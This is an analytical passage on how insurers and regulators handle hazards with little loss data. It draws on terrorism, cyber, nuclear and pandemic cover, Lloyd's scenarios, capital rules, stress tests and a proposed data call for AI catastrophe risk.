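| Owner of over 100 East Coast buildings | $300 million for $1 million | $300 million for $5 million | $75 million for $1.125 million |
| New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority | $1.5 billion for $6 million | $500 million for $18 million | $70 million for $7.5 million |
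| Gwinnett County, Georgia | $1.8 billion for $349,000 | $500 million for $502,000 | $50 million for $390,000 |

New York's transport authority paid 10.7% of the policy limit for its terrorism cover. For that premium to equal the expected loss, attacks would have to use up the whole policy about once every nine years. Gwinnett County, a suburb of Atlanta, paid 0.8%. Insurers evidently thought attacks on New York's subways and bridges were more likely, though nobody had the data to estimate how much more likely.

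Prices also rose for reasons other than terrorism. The owner of the East Coast buildings paid five times as much for a policy without terrorism cover as it had previously paid for one with it. Commercial premiums were already rising before September, and the attacks then reduced insurers' capital.

The exclusions disrupted construction and property sales because lenders usually require a borrower to insure the building that secures the loan, and many now insisted on terrorism cover. One New York contractor could not find it at any price for a 30-storey apartment block, so the bank would not finance the project, which would have employed about 500 construction workers. A sale elsewhere fell through after the buyer was quoted $6 million a year for terrorism cover on a building with a total insurance budget of $750,000. In a survey by a bond-market trade group, lenders reported suspending or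 cancelling $7 billion of commercial property loans because of problems with terrorism insurance. This was about 10% of the market for loans that banks repackage as securities.

This evidence has weaknesses. The United States was in a recession, which would have stopped some projects anyway. Hillman could not verify every firm's story, and many of the firms wanted federal help. Terrorism cover became easier to get after Congress created a federal backstop in November 2002. But a later GAO review, *Terrorism Insurance*, found that most commercial policyholders were not buying it, perhaps because they thought an attack on them unlikely. The shortage had mainly hurt owners of prominent buildings and borrowers whose lenders insisted on cover.

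Airlines lost their cover much faster, because their insurers could cancel the write-back at seven days' notice. The attacks had cost aviation insurers about $4.3 billion, roughly three times what airlines worldwide had paid in premiums in 2000. The insurers gave notice on 17 September. They offered replacement cover capped at $50 million for harm to people and property on the ground, but banks and aircraft lessors required at least $1 billion. According to FlightGlobal, the price of war cover rose from about 2 cents a passenger to $1.25.

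With so little cover, most of the world's airlines would have had to stop flying on 24 September. Governments prevented this by promising to pay claims above $50 million, up to $1 billion in Britain's case. Hayes and colleagues estimate that airlines paid $4.93 billion for insurance in 2001, compared with the $1.85 billion the market had expected before the attacks.

### NotPetya and Merck's war exclusion

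Property insurers had also been covering cyberattacks without charging for them. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and scrambled the data on their computers. The US and British governments blamed Russia's military. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, and Property Claim Services, which estimates losses for the industry, put the insured losses at more than $3 billion. About 90% of the insured losses fell under policies that did not mention cyberattacks.

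Merck lost the use of about 40,000 computers in a cyberattack and claimed $1.4 billion under its all-risks property policies. Those policies had no general exclusion for cyberattacks, so several insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. They argued that a Russian attack was hostile by any ordinary meaning of the word. Merck answered that the exclusion was about armed conflict, and that the company had been a bystander far from any fighting.

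A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. The judge reasoned that insurers had known for years that governments carry out cyberattacks but had not changed the old wording of the exclusion, so Merck could fairly assume that it referred to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in 2023. The remaining insurers, which still disputed about $700 million, settled in January 2024 before the state's highest court could rule.

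Insurers had faced a similar choice in 2001, when they publicly promised not to use their act-of-war clauses to avoid paying for the September 11 attacks. In both cases they paid for a hazard they might have thought they had excluded. US courts generally read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so an old exclusion gives an insurer little protection against a new kind of loss.

Regulators began pressing for clearer wording before the Merck ruling. In July 2017 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, told them to identify the silent cyber cover in their policies and either charge for it, limit it or exclude it. In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers trade under common rules, required its members to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. The requirement applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other types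 in later stages. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) notes that the new wordings took several years to spread across the different types of insurance.

Lloyd's let insurers comply either by explicitly covering cyber losses, which gave them a reason to charge for that cover, or by excluding the losses and leaving them with the policyholder.

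### Who pays, and who takes care

An exclusion protects the insurer's solvency but does not reduce the loss. In 1976 the cost passed to taxpayers. If terrorists had struck again in 2002, more of the cost would have fallen on property owners, their lenders and their employees, who are less able to spread losses than insurers. Victims bear the cost when the person who harmed them has neither insurance nor money.

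An exclusion also means that no insurer offers a lower premium for taking precautions against the hazard. Suppose a firm with $20 million of assets could cause $100 million of damage to its neighbours. A safety system costing $200,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of this from 1% to 0.5%, reducing expected damage by $500,000 a year. The table shows whether the firm has a reason to install it.

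| The firm's insurance | Yearly saving to the firm | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None, because insurers exclude the hazard | $100,000 | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the risk | $500,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, with the same premium either way | Nothing | No |

The uninsured firm gains only $100,000 because it cannot lose more than the $20 million it owns. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay the damages it could be held liable for, so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it.

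Silent cover belongs in the bottom row. Before 2001 insurers did not charge for terrorism cover, so an owner who made a building harder to attack saved nothing on that cover. The exclusions therefore removed very little reward for precaution. They may even have given owners who could afford their own losses a stronger reason to take precautions, because these owners now had to bear the losses in full.

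Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if insurers prevent enough losses to offset the moral hazard they create. When insurers exclude a hazard, they stop inspecting for it and stop offering discounts for good practice. But the middle row of the table assumes the insurer knows that the safety system halves the risk, and insurers exclude hazards because they lack this kind of knowledge. The bottom row may therefore be the realistic alternative to an exclusion.

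Trout also describes "charity hazard", the weaker incentive to take care when people expect the government to rescue them. An exclusion can make this worse if the uninsured firms are ones a government could not let fail, such as the airlines, which got their state guarantees within days.

### Refusal as a warning

A defender of exclusions can reply that a refusal is useful information. Insurers make money by accepting risks, so others should ask why they turn down a customer who is willing to pay. In April 1976, Merck relayed its insurer's warning to the US health secretary, more than two months before Merck's cover was due to end. Officials did not take the warning literally and did not speak to the insurers themselves until June. Theodore Cooper, the senior health official involved, later said he should have gone to the insurers directly and much sooner.

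Such a warning is hard to interpret, though, because an insurer may refuse cover when it thinks a loss is likely, when one event could cause too many claims at once, or when it has just lost much of its capital. In 1976 the insurers refused because they feared legal bills, so their refusal gave officials no information about the vaccine's safety. After 2001 the insurer of Cleveland's public schools excluded terrorism, as the insurers of famous skyscrapers did. The schools were presumably in much less danger, and prices would have shown that difference.

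The lack of an exclusion does not show that a hazard is safe. Insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge until September 2001 because they had hardly thought about it. They may also keep covering a hazard that worries them if they expect to lose customers by excluding it. Insurance Insider reports that competition is making some insurers reluctant to exclude AI losses, though others are beginning to do so.

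Exclusions can also create demand for separate, explicit cover. By April 2002, seven insurers were actively selling stand-alone terrorism policies, though their limits were often too low for large buildings. Cyber insurance also grew as a separate product while insurers excluded cyber losses from other policies. A separate policy has its own premium and claims record, so the insurer has a reason to study the hazard and some data to use.

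Airlines also got a new market, in which five companies led the sale of cover for damage on the ground above the $50 million sublimit, generally up to $1 billion. According to one analyst, such a policy from the US insurer AIG cost about $3.10 a passenger at first and $2.25 by early 2002. Government cover cost only $7.50 a flight, and some governments charged nothing. Delegates to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, worried at a December 2001 meeting that free state cover gave insurers little reason to return, according to the agency's *Special Group on Aviation War Risk Insurance* (2001). Britain later told cargo airlines to buy the first $150 million of their cover from private insurers.

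## Can scenarios and capital rules replace missing probabilities?

An insurer that keeps covering a hazard it cannot price still needs to know whether it could pay the claims. It can check without a probability by describing one disaster in detail and adding up what it would owe. Regulators run similar exercises across many insurers and also set minimum levels of capital.

### Adding up the claims from one disaster

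In a scenario exercise, the insurer specifies an event, lists the policies that would pay out, estimates the claims, and compares the total with its capital.

Suppose a cyber insurer with $400 million of capital considers what would happen if a large cloud-computing provider went down for five days. It finds that 300 of its customers depend on that provider and expects an average claim of $1 million, so its gross loss (before reinsurance) is $300 million. Reinsurers pay the part between $100 million and $300 million, which leaves a net loss of $100 million that the insurer can survive.

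None of these steps uses the chance of an outage, but the result depends heavily on the average claim. If the average claim is $2 million, the gross loss doubles to $600 million. Because the reinsurance runs out, the net loss quadruples to $400 million, leaving the insurer with nothing.

### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's of London requires its syndicates, the separately funded insurers that make up its market, to run exercises like this every year. Its overview, *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, sorts the events into three sets.

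| Set | Events | Who reports a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Two Atlantic windstorms in a row; windstorms in Florida, the Gulf of Mexico, Europe and Japan; earthquakes in California, New Madrid and Japan; a UK flood; terrorism; cyber risks | Every syndicate |
| Chosen by the syndicate | Two serious events that the other scenarios miss | Every syndicate |
| Specialist | Marine event, loss of a major complex, aviation collision, satellite, liability and political risks | Syndicates whose estimated loss exceeds a threshold |

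No event on the 2026 list mentions AI. An AI failure could still contribute to a cyber or liability scenario, and a syndicate that considered AI its largest unlisted danger could make it one of the two events it chooses itself.

In *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), Lloyd's caps a syndicate's loss from a scenario, before reinsurance, at 80% of the sum of its required capital and expected profit. After reinsurance, the cap is 30%. If the cyber insurer above were a syndicate and this sum were $400 million, its losses would be within both caps, at 75% before reinsurance and 25% after. A 10% rise in the average claim would raise them to 82.5% and 32.5%, over both caps, and the insurer would have to sell less cover.

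These caps limit a syndicate's exposure without anyone estimating how likely the event is. But for syndicates with their own computer models of risk, the caps don't apply to the two events they choose themselves. Such a syndicate could report a ruinous AI scenario without breaching the caps. Lloyd's now requires syndicates to name and describe both events, so it should be able to count how many syndicates have chosen an AI disaster.

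Lloyd's is revising its cyber scenarios but has not said what will change. *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief of performance and strategy, announced the revision in May 2026. She asked insurers to push Lloyd's further and warned that catastrophe assumptions are "widely open to interpretation" in a market with no record of past catastrophes. In its July guidance, Lloyd's asks for four cyber scenarios and mentions no new ones.

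Turk also complained that underwriters don't always make clear whether a cyber policy covers liability to other people. This affects the second step of the exercise, since an insurer cannot list its exposed policies if it doesn't know what they cover. Insurance Times reports that Lloyd's is working on clearer wording with the market's trade association.

Lloyd's publishes a separate series of nine research scenarios with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. One describes simultaneous cyberattacks on financial firms that could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in lost output, according to CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack*. Insurance claims would be a different figure. Lloyd's says the research neither replaces nor informs the mandatory scenarios, so no syndicate has to hold more capital because of it.

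Unlike the mandatory caps, the research scenarios include probabilities. The researchers model three levels of severity, estimate the chance of the event within five years, and multiply the loss by that chance to get an expected loss. Readers can use the results to compare a cyberattack with a pandemic, but no insurer's solvency depends on whether the probabilities are right.

### The one-in-200 rule

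Insurers' capital requirements depend on probabilities, because Solvency II sets them by the one-in-200 test described earlier. Britain kept this test in Solvency UK, its own version of the rules. Lloyd's also requires syndicates to report a one-in-200 loss for non-natural disasters. Somebody must therefore put a probability on a catastrophic cyberattack, with hardly any records to base it on.

The rule can miss large but unlikely losses. As in the earlier example of 10,000 policies with a common cause, an insurer whose only exposure is to an event with a yearly chance of 0.4% needs no capital, whether the event would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

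Swiss regulators instead use the average loss in the worst 1% of years. The event happens in 40% of those years, so the average is 0.4 times its cost, or $0.4 billion for the smaller event and $40 billion for the larger one. The table shows how the two measures change with the estimated chance of the $100 billion event.

| Yearly chance | Capital under the one-in-200 rule | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
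|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing | $10 billion |
| 0.4% | Nothing | $40 billion |
| 0.6% | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion |

If the estimated annual probability of a $100 billion disaster rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, the one-in-200 capital requirement jumps by $100 billion, while the Swiss requirement rises from $40 billion to $60 billion. The Swiss measure is less sensitive to errors in the probability, but it still requires an estimate, and $40 billion would not cover the loss if the disaster happened.

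The result changes a little for most insurers, because they have other business. The rare event uses up 0.4 percentage points of the permitted 0.5% chance of ruin, so the insurer needs enough capital to survive roughly a one-in-1,000 year on everything else. This raises the capital requirement, but by the same amount whether the insurer loses $1 billion or $100 billion in the event, provided either loss would exceed its capital.

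A Lloyd's rule covers part of this gap. For syndicates with their own models, claims in a one-in-500 year may not exceed 135% of claims in a one-in-200 year. A syndicate whose one-in-200 claims are $500 million may have one-in-500 claims of at most $675 million. A $1 billion event with a 0.4% chance would breach this limit, but the same event with a 0.1% chance may well not. For syndicates without their own models, the equivalent check covers only natural catastrophes.

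Solvency II uses a scenario instead of a probability in a few places. Insurers without their own models calculate their capital for a large fire by finding the circle, 200 metres in radius, that contains their greatest concentration of insured buildings, and assuming that all of those buildings are destroyed. No insurer has to estimate how often this happens, because the regulators in effect made that judgement for everyone when they chose the radius. A similar rule for AI would need another way to identify which policies one failure could affect, since customers of the same model may be anywhere.

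### Stress tests and the comfort they give

Supervisors also run scenarios on many insurers at once. In May 2026 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, put 25 insurers through a simulated three-week crisis that included a financial market crash, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a severe British windstorm. The regulator published the results on 23 November, and Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports them.

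The insurers together began with 183% of their required capital. The market crash caused the largest drop, to 158%, and no insurer fell below its own requirement. Reinsurance absorbed about 72% of the insured losses.

The ransomware attack caused fairly small gross losses, but its net losses were in the same range as those of the natural disasters, so reinsurers must have taken a smaller share of the cyber claims. The cyber figures are also the least reliable in the test, because the insurers relied mostly on professional judgement, their methods varied considerably, and several could not find out which technology their customers depended on. Actuarial Post's *Bank of England warns Insurers of gaps in cyber response* reports that in an earlier exercise with 54 insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates, the regulator found firms unsure how likely ransomware attacks, data leaks and cloud outages were.

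Some insurers planned to survive with money or shared reinsurance from their parent groups. The regulator did not test whether those groups could still pay in the same crisis. Without such measures, most participants would have breached their own risk limits, though not the legal minimum.

The Bank of England stressed that it had designed the exercise to examine crisis management and recovery plans, not to pass or fail individual firms. Others took more reassurance from the results. Lloyd's welcomed them in *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test highlights the resilience of the Lloyd's market* (2026), and an actuary at the accounting firm KPMG drew a similar lesson for the whole country in *Britain stress-tested insurers – it should have confidence in them* (Dreksler, 2026).

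That confidence is reasonable for a market crash or a windstorm, where long records help people judge how severe the test was. It is less reasonable for the ransomware attack, because surviving a cyber scenario is reassuring only if worse ones are very unlikely, and the insurers had too little information to conclude that.

In September, British insurers urged the Bank to rethink the test's live format, citing heavy reporting demands (Seers and Tinson, 2026, *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test*). The regulator has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029, but it is testing disruption at a cloud provider and expects to release findings in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

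Climate exercises have drawn the sharpest criticism for being too mild. In 2021 the Bank of England asked large banks and insurers to work through three 30-year scenarios, in which governments acted early, acted late or took no further action on climate change. It did not use the results to set capital requirements. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), written by Sandy Trust and colleagues for Britain's actuarial profession and the University of Exeter, criticised the models that financial firms commonly use in such exercises. Many of these models leave out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and knock-on effects, such as mass migration. Some therefore show implausibly little economic harm from a much hotter world, which may lead a board to conclude that it has nothing to worry about.

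A mild scenario can still be useful. The 2026 test revealed weak cyber data and doubtful support from parent groups, although every insurer survived it. Without a probability, nobody can show how harsh a scenario should be, so a harsher one would also have critics. What regulators call a reverse stress test can avoid this problem by starting from an insurer's failure and working backwards to what would cause it. The cyber insurer in the earlier example fails once the average claim reaches $2 million. Its managers can then ask whether they have good reason to rule that out.

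### The US Treasury's yearly question

The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate the cost of a hypothetical terrorist attack. This exercise, known as the data call, is part of the federal programme that shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. The data call began in 2016 and became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. At least nine in ten of the relevant companies respond.

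The 2024 version, which opens *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It gave the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium, the wind direction, and the districts the fallout would reach. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business income and injured workers' medical costs. With an exact time and place, an insurer can work out which of its policies would pay.

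*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this year's version. In it, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, and malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer estimates its total loss and how much of that it and the government would each pay. The Treasury receives the insurers' estimates combined and anonymised. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

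The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors want the government to run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. Insurers already know how to estimate the losses from a blackout, a cyberattack or an epidemic, whatever its cause. The Treasury can compel them to take part, which a private market cannot do. More than 700 insurers were expected to answer in 2017, whereas Lloyd's drew on 57 underwriting firms for its scenario exercises in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Even rough answers could help, because people who work through a disaster in detail often notice precautions they could take now.

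Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster might be global and set off further disasters, while each data call describes a few events and asks a limited set of questions. But they argue that nobody can know whether the method works for AI without trying it, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in autumn 2001.

Exclusions create another problem. If insurers report only the claims they would owe, the losses they report will shrink as they exclude AI from their policies. They would report almost nothing for a $100 billion disaster that fell entirely on excluded losses. An AI data call would therefore also have to include uninsured damage, which insurers have less experience estimating.

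The essay's claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears is harder to accept. An insurer's estimate of the losses from the Atlanta bomb would be the same whether such an attack is likely or nearly impossible. Underwriters would also have to estimate how likely a disaster is before they could discount it as far-fetched.

*Dark Speculation* proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and that independent underwriters then give each a probability and a range of losses. The paper sorts disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has yet imagined. An estimate based on past losses leaves out the last two groups. Writing scenarios moves some disasters from the third group to the second, so underwriters can at least include them in their estimates.

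In the simplest model in the paper, disasters arrive at random at an average rate λ per year, and each causes a loss Z:

expected yearly loss = λ × the average of Z

Suppose familiar AI incidents cost $1 billion each and happen once every five years, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. A scenario team then describes an unprecedented disaster that would cost $500 billion. If underwriters put its chance at one in 1,000 a year, it adds $500 million a year to the expected loss and more than triples the total. At one in 100,000, it adds only $5 million. The scenario team can estimate the size of the disaster, but the expected loss still depends heavily on a probability that nobody can check.

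Detailed stories may also distort that probability. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though any flood caused by a Californian earthquake would also be a flood in North America. Underwriters who read a vivid account of an AI disaster could make the same mistake, and keeping them separate from the people who wrote the account would not prevent this.

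### What a loss estimate can decide alone

Some decisions need no probability. An insurer can use a loss estimate to set its policy limits, so that one event cannot ruin it. A government can see how the cost of a disaster would be divided between insurers, their customers and taxpayers. If two precautions cost the same and one prevents twice as much damage from the same event, that one is the better choice.

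A loss estimate can also narrow a dispute about probability to whether the chance is above a threshold. A precaution that costs C a year and would prevent a loss of L is worth its cost on average if the yearly chance of that loss is greater than C / L. For a precaution that costs $50 million a year and would prevent a $100 billion disaster, the threshold is one in 2,000. Experts who disagree over whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 1,000 can still agree to pay for it, but those who think the chance is one in 100,000 would not agree on this basis.

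To set a price, however, an insurer needs a probability as well as an estimate of the damage. The expected loss from a $100 billion disaster is $1 billion a year if its annual chance is 1%, but $10 million if the chance is 0.01%. Severity alone also doesn't show which hazard deserves attention first. A $10 billion loss with a one-in-50 chance has twice the expected loss of a $100 billion disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance.

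A regulator could try to avoid estimating probabilities by making insurers hold enough capital for every severe scenario. If investors want a 10% return, capital for the $100 billion disaster alone would cost $10 billion a year, which policyholders would have to pay. That might be worthwhile for a disaster expected once a decade, but hardly for one expected once in 10,000 years.

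## How well have insurers judged hazards with little loss data?

Insurers partly guess when they set premiums for hazards with few loss records. In an appendix to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout examines their record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing hazards they recognise but struggle to quantify ("known unknowns"), but have suffered ruinous losses from hazards they had never considered ("unknown unknowns").

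If this is right, insurers could price AI risks reasonably well once they recognised them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The company did not fund the research, and Trout concedes some of the objections below.

Trout relies heavily on the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums earned, and gives 40% to 60% as the usual target. A ratio above 90% suggests insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, while one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

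### Reactor accidents

Nuclear insurance is a useful test because the US government made its own estimate of the same hazard. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactor safety, published a study known as the Rasmussen report. It put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

The insurers published no such figure, but Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, inferred one from their premiums:

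P = R × F × (1 − N) / (S × A)

The premium for insuring a reactor can be used to estimate the yearly chance of an accident that uses up its cover. One pool of insurers charged up to $1.75 million a year for $300 million of property cover. Expenses took 30% of the premium, and accidents large enough to use up the cover accounted for 75% of expected losses. This gives a yearly chance of 1.75 × 0.75 × 0.7 / 300, or one in 327, before adjusting for investment income, refunds and similar items. For the commercial pools as a whole, Chernick and colleagues settled on about one in 400, with extremes of one in 200 and one in 750.

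The premiums therefore implied a risk about 50 times as high as the Rasmussen report's estimate. Trout takes this as evidence of the insurers' foresight, but the premiums date from 1981, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. By early 1981 the larger US reactors had run for 416 reactor-years, with one accident that ended a plant's life. That rate is close to the one the premiums implied, so the insurers could have reached their estimate from the accident record alone.

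Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes how Herbert Denenberg, a Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, used them in 1973 to estimate the chance of an accident for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of liability cover on a typical reactor. The price fell to $1,000 per million for cover between $40 million and $95 million, and they sold nothing above that. Denenberg assumed that 58% of each premium was available for claims, so the price of the top layer implied a yearly chance of 0.058%, or about one in 1,700, of an accident that costly. For an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, which led to $25 million in settled damage claims, Wood puts the yearly chance at about one in 1,060.

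| Basis of the estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 premiums | $25 million of damage claims | 1 in 1,060 |
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | $25 million of damage claims | 1 in 33,000 |
| US record up to Three Mile Island | $25 million of damage claims | 1 in 500 |
| Rasmussen report, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1981 premiums | Accident that uses up most or all of the cover | 1 in 400 |
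| US record to early 1981, larger reactors | Accident that ended a plant's life | 1 in 416 |

The 1973 premiums implied an accident rate about half that in the US record, while the Rasmussen report's rate was 1/66 of the recorded one. Wood concludes that the insurers were more accurate than the government. That seems right, although a single accident cannot show how accurate the insurers were. The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years was 38% if the true rate was one in 1,060, as the premiums implied, but only 1.5% if it was one in 33,000, as the Rasmussen report estimated.

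Trout also cites an NRC review of actual events, Taylor's *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (1992), as proof that the insurers' figure was better. The review does not mention insurers. For each near miss since 1969, NRC staff estimated the chance that it would have led to core damage, then added up these estimates for each year. The yearly total fell substantially after the 1970s, which Taylor credits largely to better equipment, procedures and training after Three Mile Island. Taylor trusts this trend but warns that the absolute frequencies are very uncertain.

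An earlier study of near misses supports Trout more directly. It estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, according to an NRC notice (1982). That is between one in 590 and one in 220, a range that includes the insurers' one in 400. The nuclear industry's own safety institute replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. An estimate 30 times lower would be close to the Rasmussen report's figure. But according to the NRC (1983), the institute had counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any near misses after 1979, and had allowed for repairs made since the accidents.

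About 100 US reactors then ran for four decades without another core melt. A constant rate of one melt per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Either reactors became much safer, as Taylor's trend suggests, or the 1981 premiums had overstated the risk.

### A belief or a loading

These calculations treat the premium, minus expenses, as the insurers' expected loss. But insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, as Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, so a high premium does not necessarily mean they thought reactors were very dangerous.

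Wood reports that the general manager of the nuclear pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, which was exactly the price of the top layer in 1973. If the insurers had put the chance of a loss at one in 20,000, their expected loss would have been $50 per million, and they would still have charged $1,000. We can therefore infer almost nothing about their beliefs from the one-in-1,700 figure. The one-in-1,060 figure is more informative because it corresponds to a price of about $1,600 per million, well above the minimum.

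Chernick and colleagues assumed that the 1981 premiums contained no separate charge for risk, arguing that even a total loss, spread over many companies, would cost the pools' members only about 4% of a year's profits. But insurers in the surveys described earlier charged up to twice as much when the odds were disputed. If the pools also doubled their premiums, their real estimate was closer to one in 800. Doubling could not explain the whole gap between the pools' estimate and the Rasmussen report's, which would take a 50-fold mark-up.

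Part of the gap may come from comparing different events, since an accident can use up a reactor's property insurance without melting the core. Chernick and colleagues list this as one of four possible explanations. The others are a bias in the Rasmussen report, different evidence behind the insurers' estimates, and a missing term in the formula.

The formula is least informative for a mutual insurer. One mutual, owned by the power companies, could bill its members for up to 14 times their annual premium after an accident. Its ordinary premium was consistent with an accident probability anywhere from one in 277 to one in 2,173, depending on how much it planned to rely on those bills.

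A politician deciding in 1975 how far to trust nuclear reactors would have learned more from the insurers' prices than from the Rasmussen report, even if those prices were high only because the insurers were unsure of the risk.

### Cyberattacks

*Don't Cry for the Cyber Insurance Industry* (Peterson, 2022) lists cyber insurance loss ratios for 2017 to 2021 from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators. Figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the rating agency AM Best and may not be strictly comparable with the NAIC's. Reinsurance News reports that AM Best's ratio rose by 4.3 points to 53.0% in 2025, which implies 48.7% in 2024.

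| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | WannaCry and NotPetya attacks |
| 2018 | 35.3% | |
| 2019 | 44.6% | |
| 2020 | 66.9% | Ransomware surge, pandemic |
| 2021 | 66.4% | Ransomware surge, pandemic |
| 2024 | 48.7% | CrowdStrike outage |
| 2025 | 53.0% | |

Trout counts 2017 as a success because the ratio stayed low despite two large attacks. But most of the insured losses from NotPetya, including Merck's, fell under policies with silent cover, so they weren't paid from the premiums in the table.

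By Trout's standard, the ratios for 2017 and 2018 are also low enough to suggest overpricing. This may not be a fault, since a premium that includes enough for a rare disaster will look too high in every year without one. But a low ratio is weak evidence of accurate pricing, because overcharging also produces a low ratio.

The ratio then doubled between 2017 and 2020 as ransomware claims rose. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when companies sent staff to work from home with weaker security, and so treats it as a failure to foresee COVID-19. The timing only partly fits, since the ratio had already risen by nine points in 2019. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* gives a steeper rise at Lloyd's, from a projected 37% on policies written in 2015 to 129% on those written in 2019, although some of the 2019 policies were still in force during the pandemic. In any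 case, cyber insurers have to expect that criminals will often change their methods to exploit new weaknesses.

Insurers recovered by raising prices. Rates rose by more than 25% on average in each quarter of 2021, according to Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers figures cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Best's Market Segment Report*. Claims and expenses came to about 92% of premiums that year, so the business as a whole still made money. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows that US insurers' cyber premiums grew by 75% in 2021 while the number of policies fell by 7%. The average policy therefore cost almost 90% more.

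Insurers made this correction quickly, but only after the claims had arrived. They could do so because policies usually last a year and the losses came as many separate claims, none large enough to ruin the market.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide. Trout gives estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion for the insured loss, and sees the lack of large price rises afterwards as another sign of sound pricing. The higher estimate is about a tenth of the nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums that insurers collected worldwide that year. Trout also lists an estimate of $30 billion for a one-in-250-year cyber catastrophe in the United States, which is more than three times the country's cyber premiums in 2024. Insurers have not yet faced a cyber event of that size.

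The 2025 loss ratio of 53% is within Trout's target range, and Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that AM Best still considers cyber insurance profitable worldwide. However, Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that US prices fell in early 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, says insurers raised prices immediately during the ransomware surge but are now cutting them faster as the loss ratio rises.

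### COVID-19

Life insurers modeled pandemics long before COVID-19, and Solvency II required them to hold capital against a pandemic. Trout says they came through COVID-19 fairly well. Their losses were also smaller because the disease mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance than working parents do, and because insurers that also pay pensions save money when pensioners die early. A disease as deadly to young adults as the 1918 influenza would have been a harder test.

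Business interruption insurers did much worse. Their policies replace the income a firm loses when it cannot trade, typically after a fire or flood, and some also cover closures caused by disease. Trout says these insurers failed to foresee long lockdowns, and that many thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them.

The most important British ruling came from a test case brought in 2020 by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how insurers treat their customers. It asked the courts to interpret sample policies from eight insurers. Several of these policies covered losses from an infectious disease within 25 miles of the business. The insurers argued that this wording referred to a local outbreak, and that their customers would have lost the same income because of cases elsewhere. In January 2021 the Supreme Court largely ruled for the policyholders. It reasoned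 that the government had imposed restrictions because of all the cases in the country taken together, so each case was a cause of the lost income. A business could therefore claim under such a clause if at least one case had occurred within 25 miles of it before the restrictions began.

US insurers won most of their cases, usually because their policies required physical damage to property. Many of those policies also had a virus exclusion, which the Insurance Services Office drafted in 2006 after the SARS outbreak.

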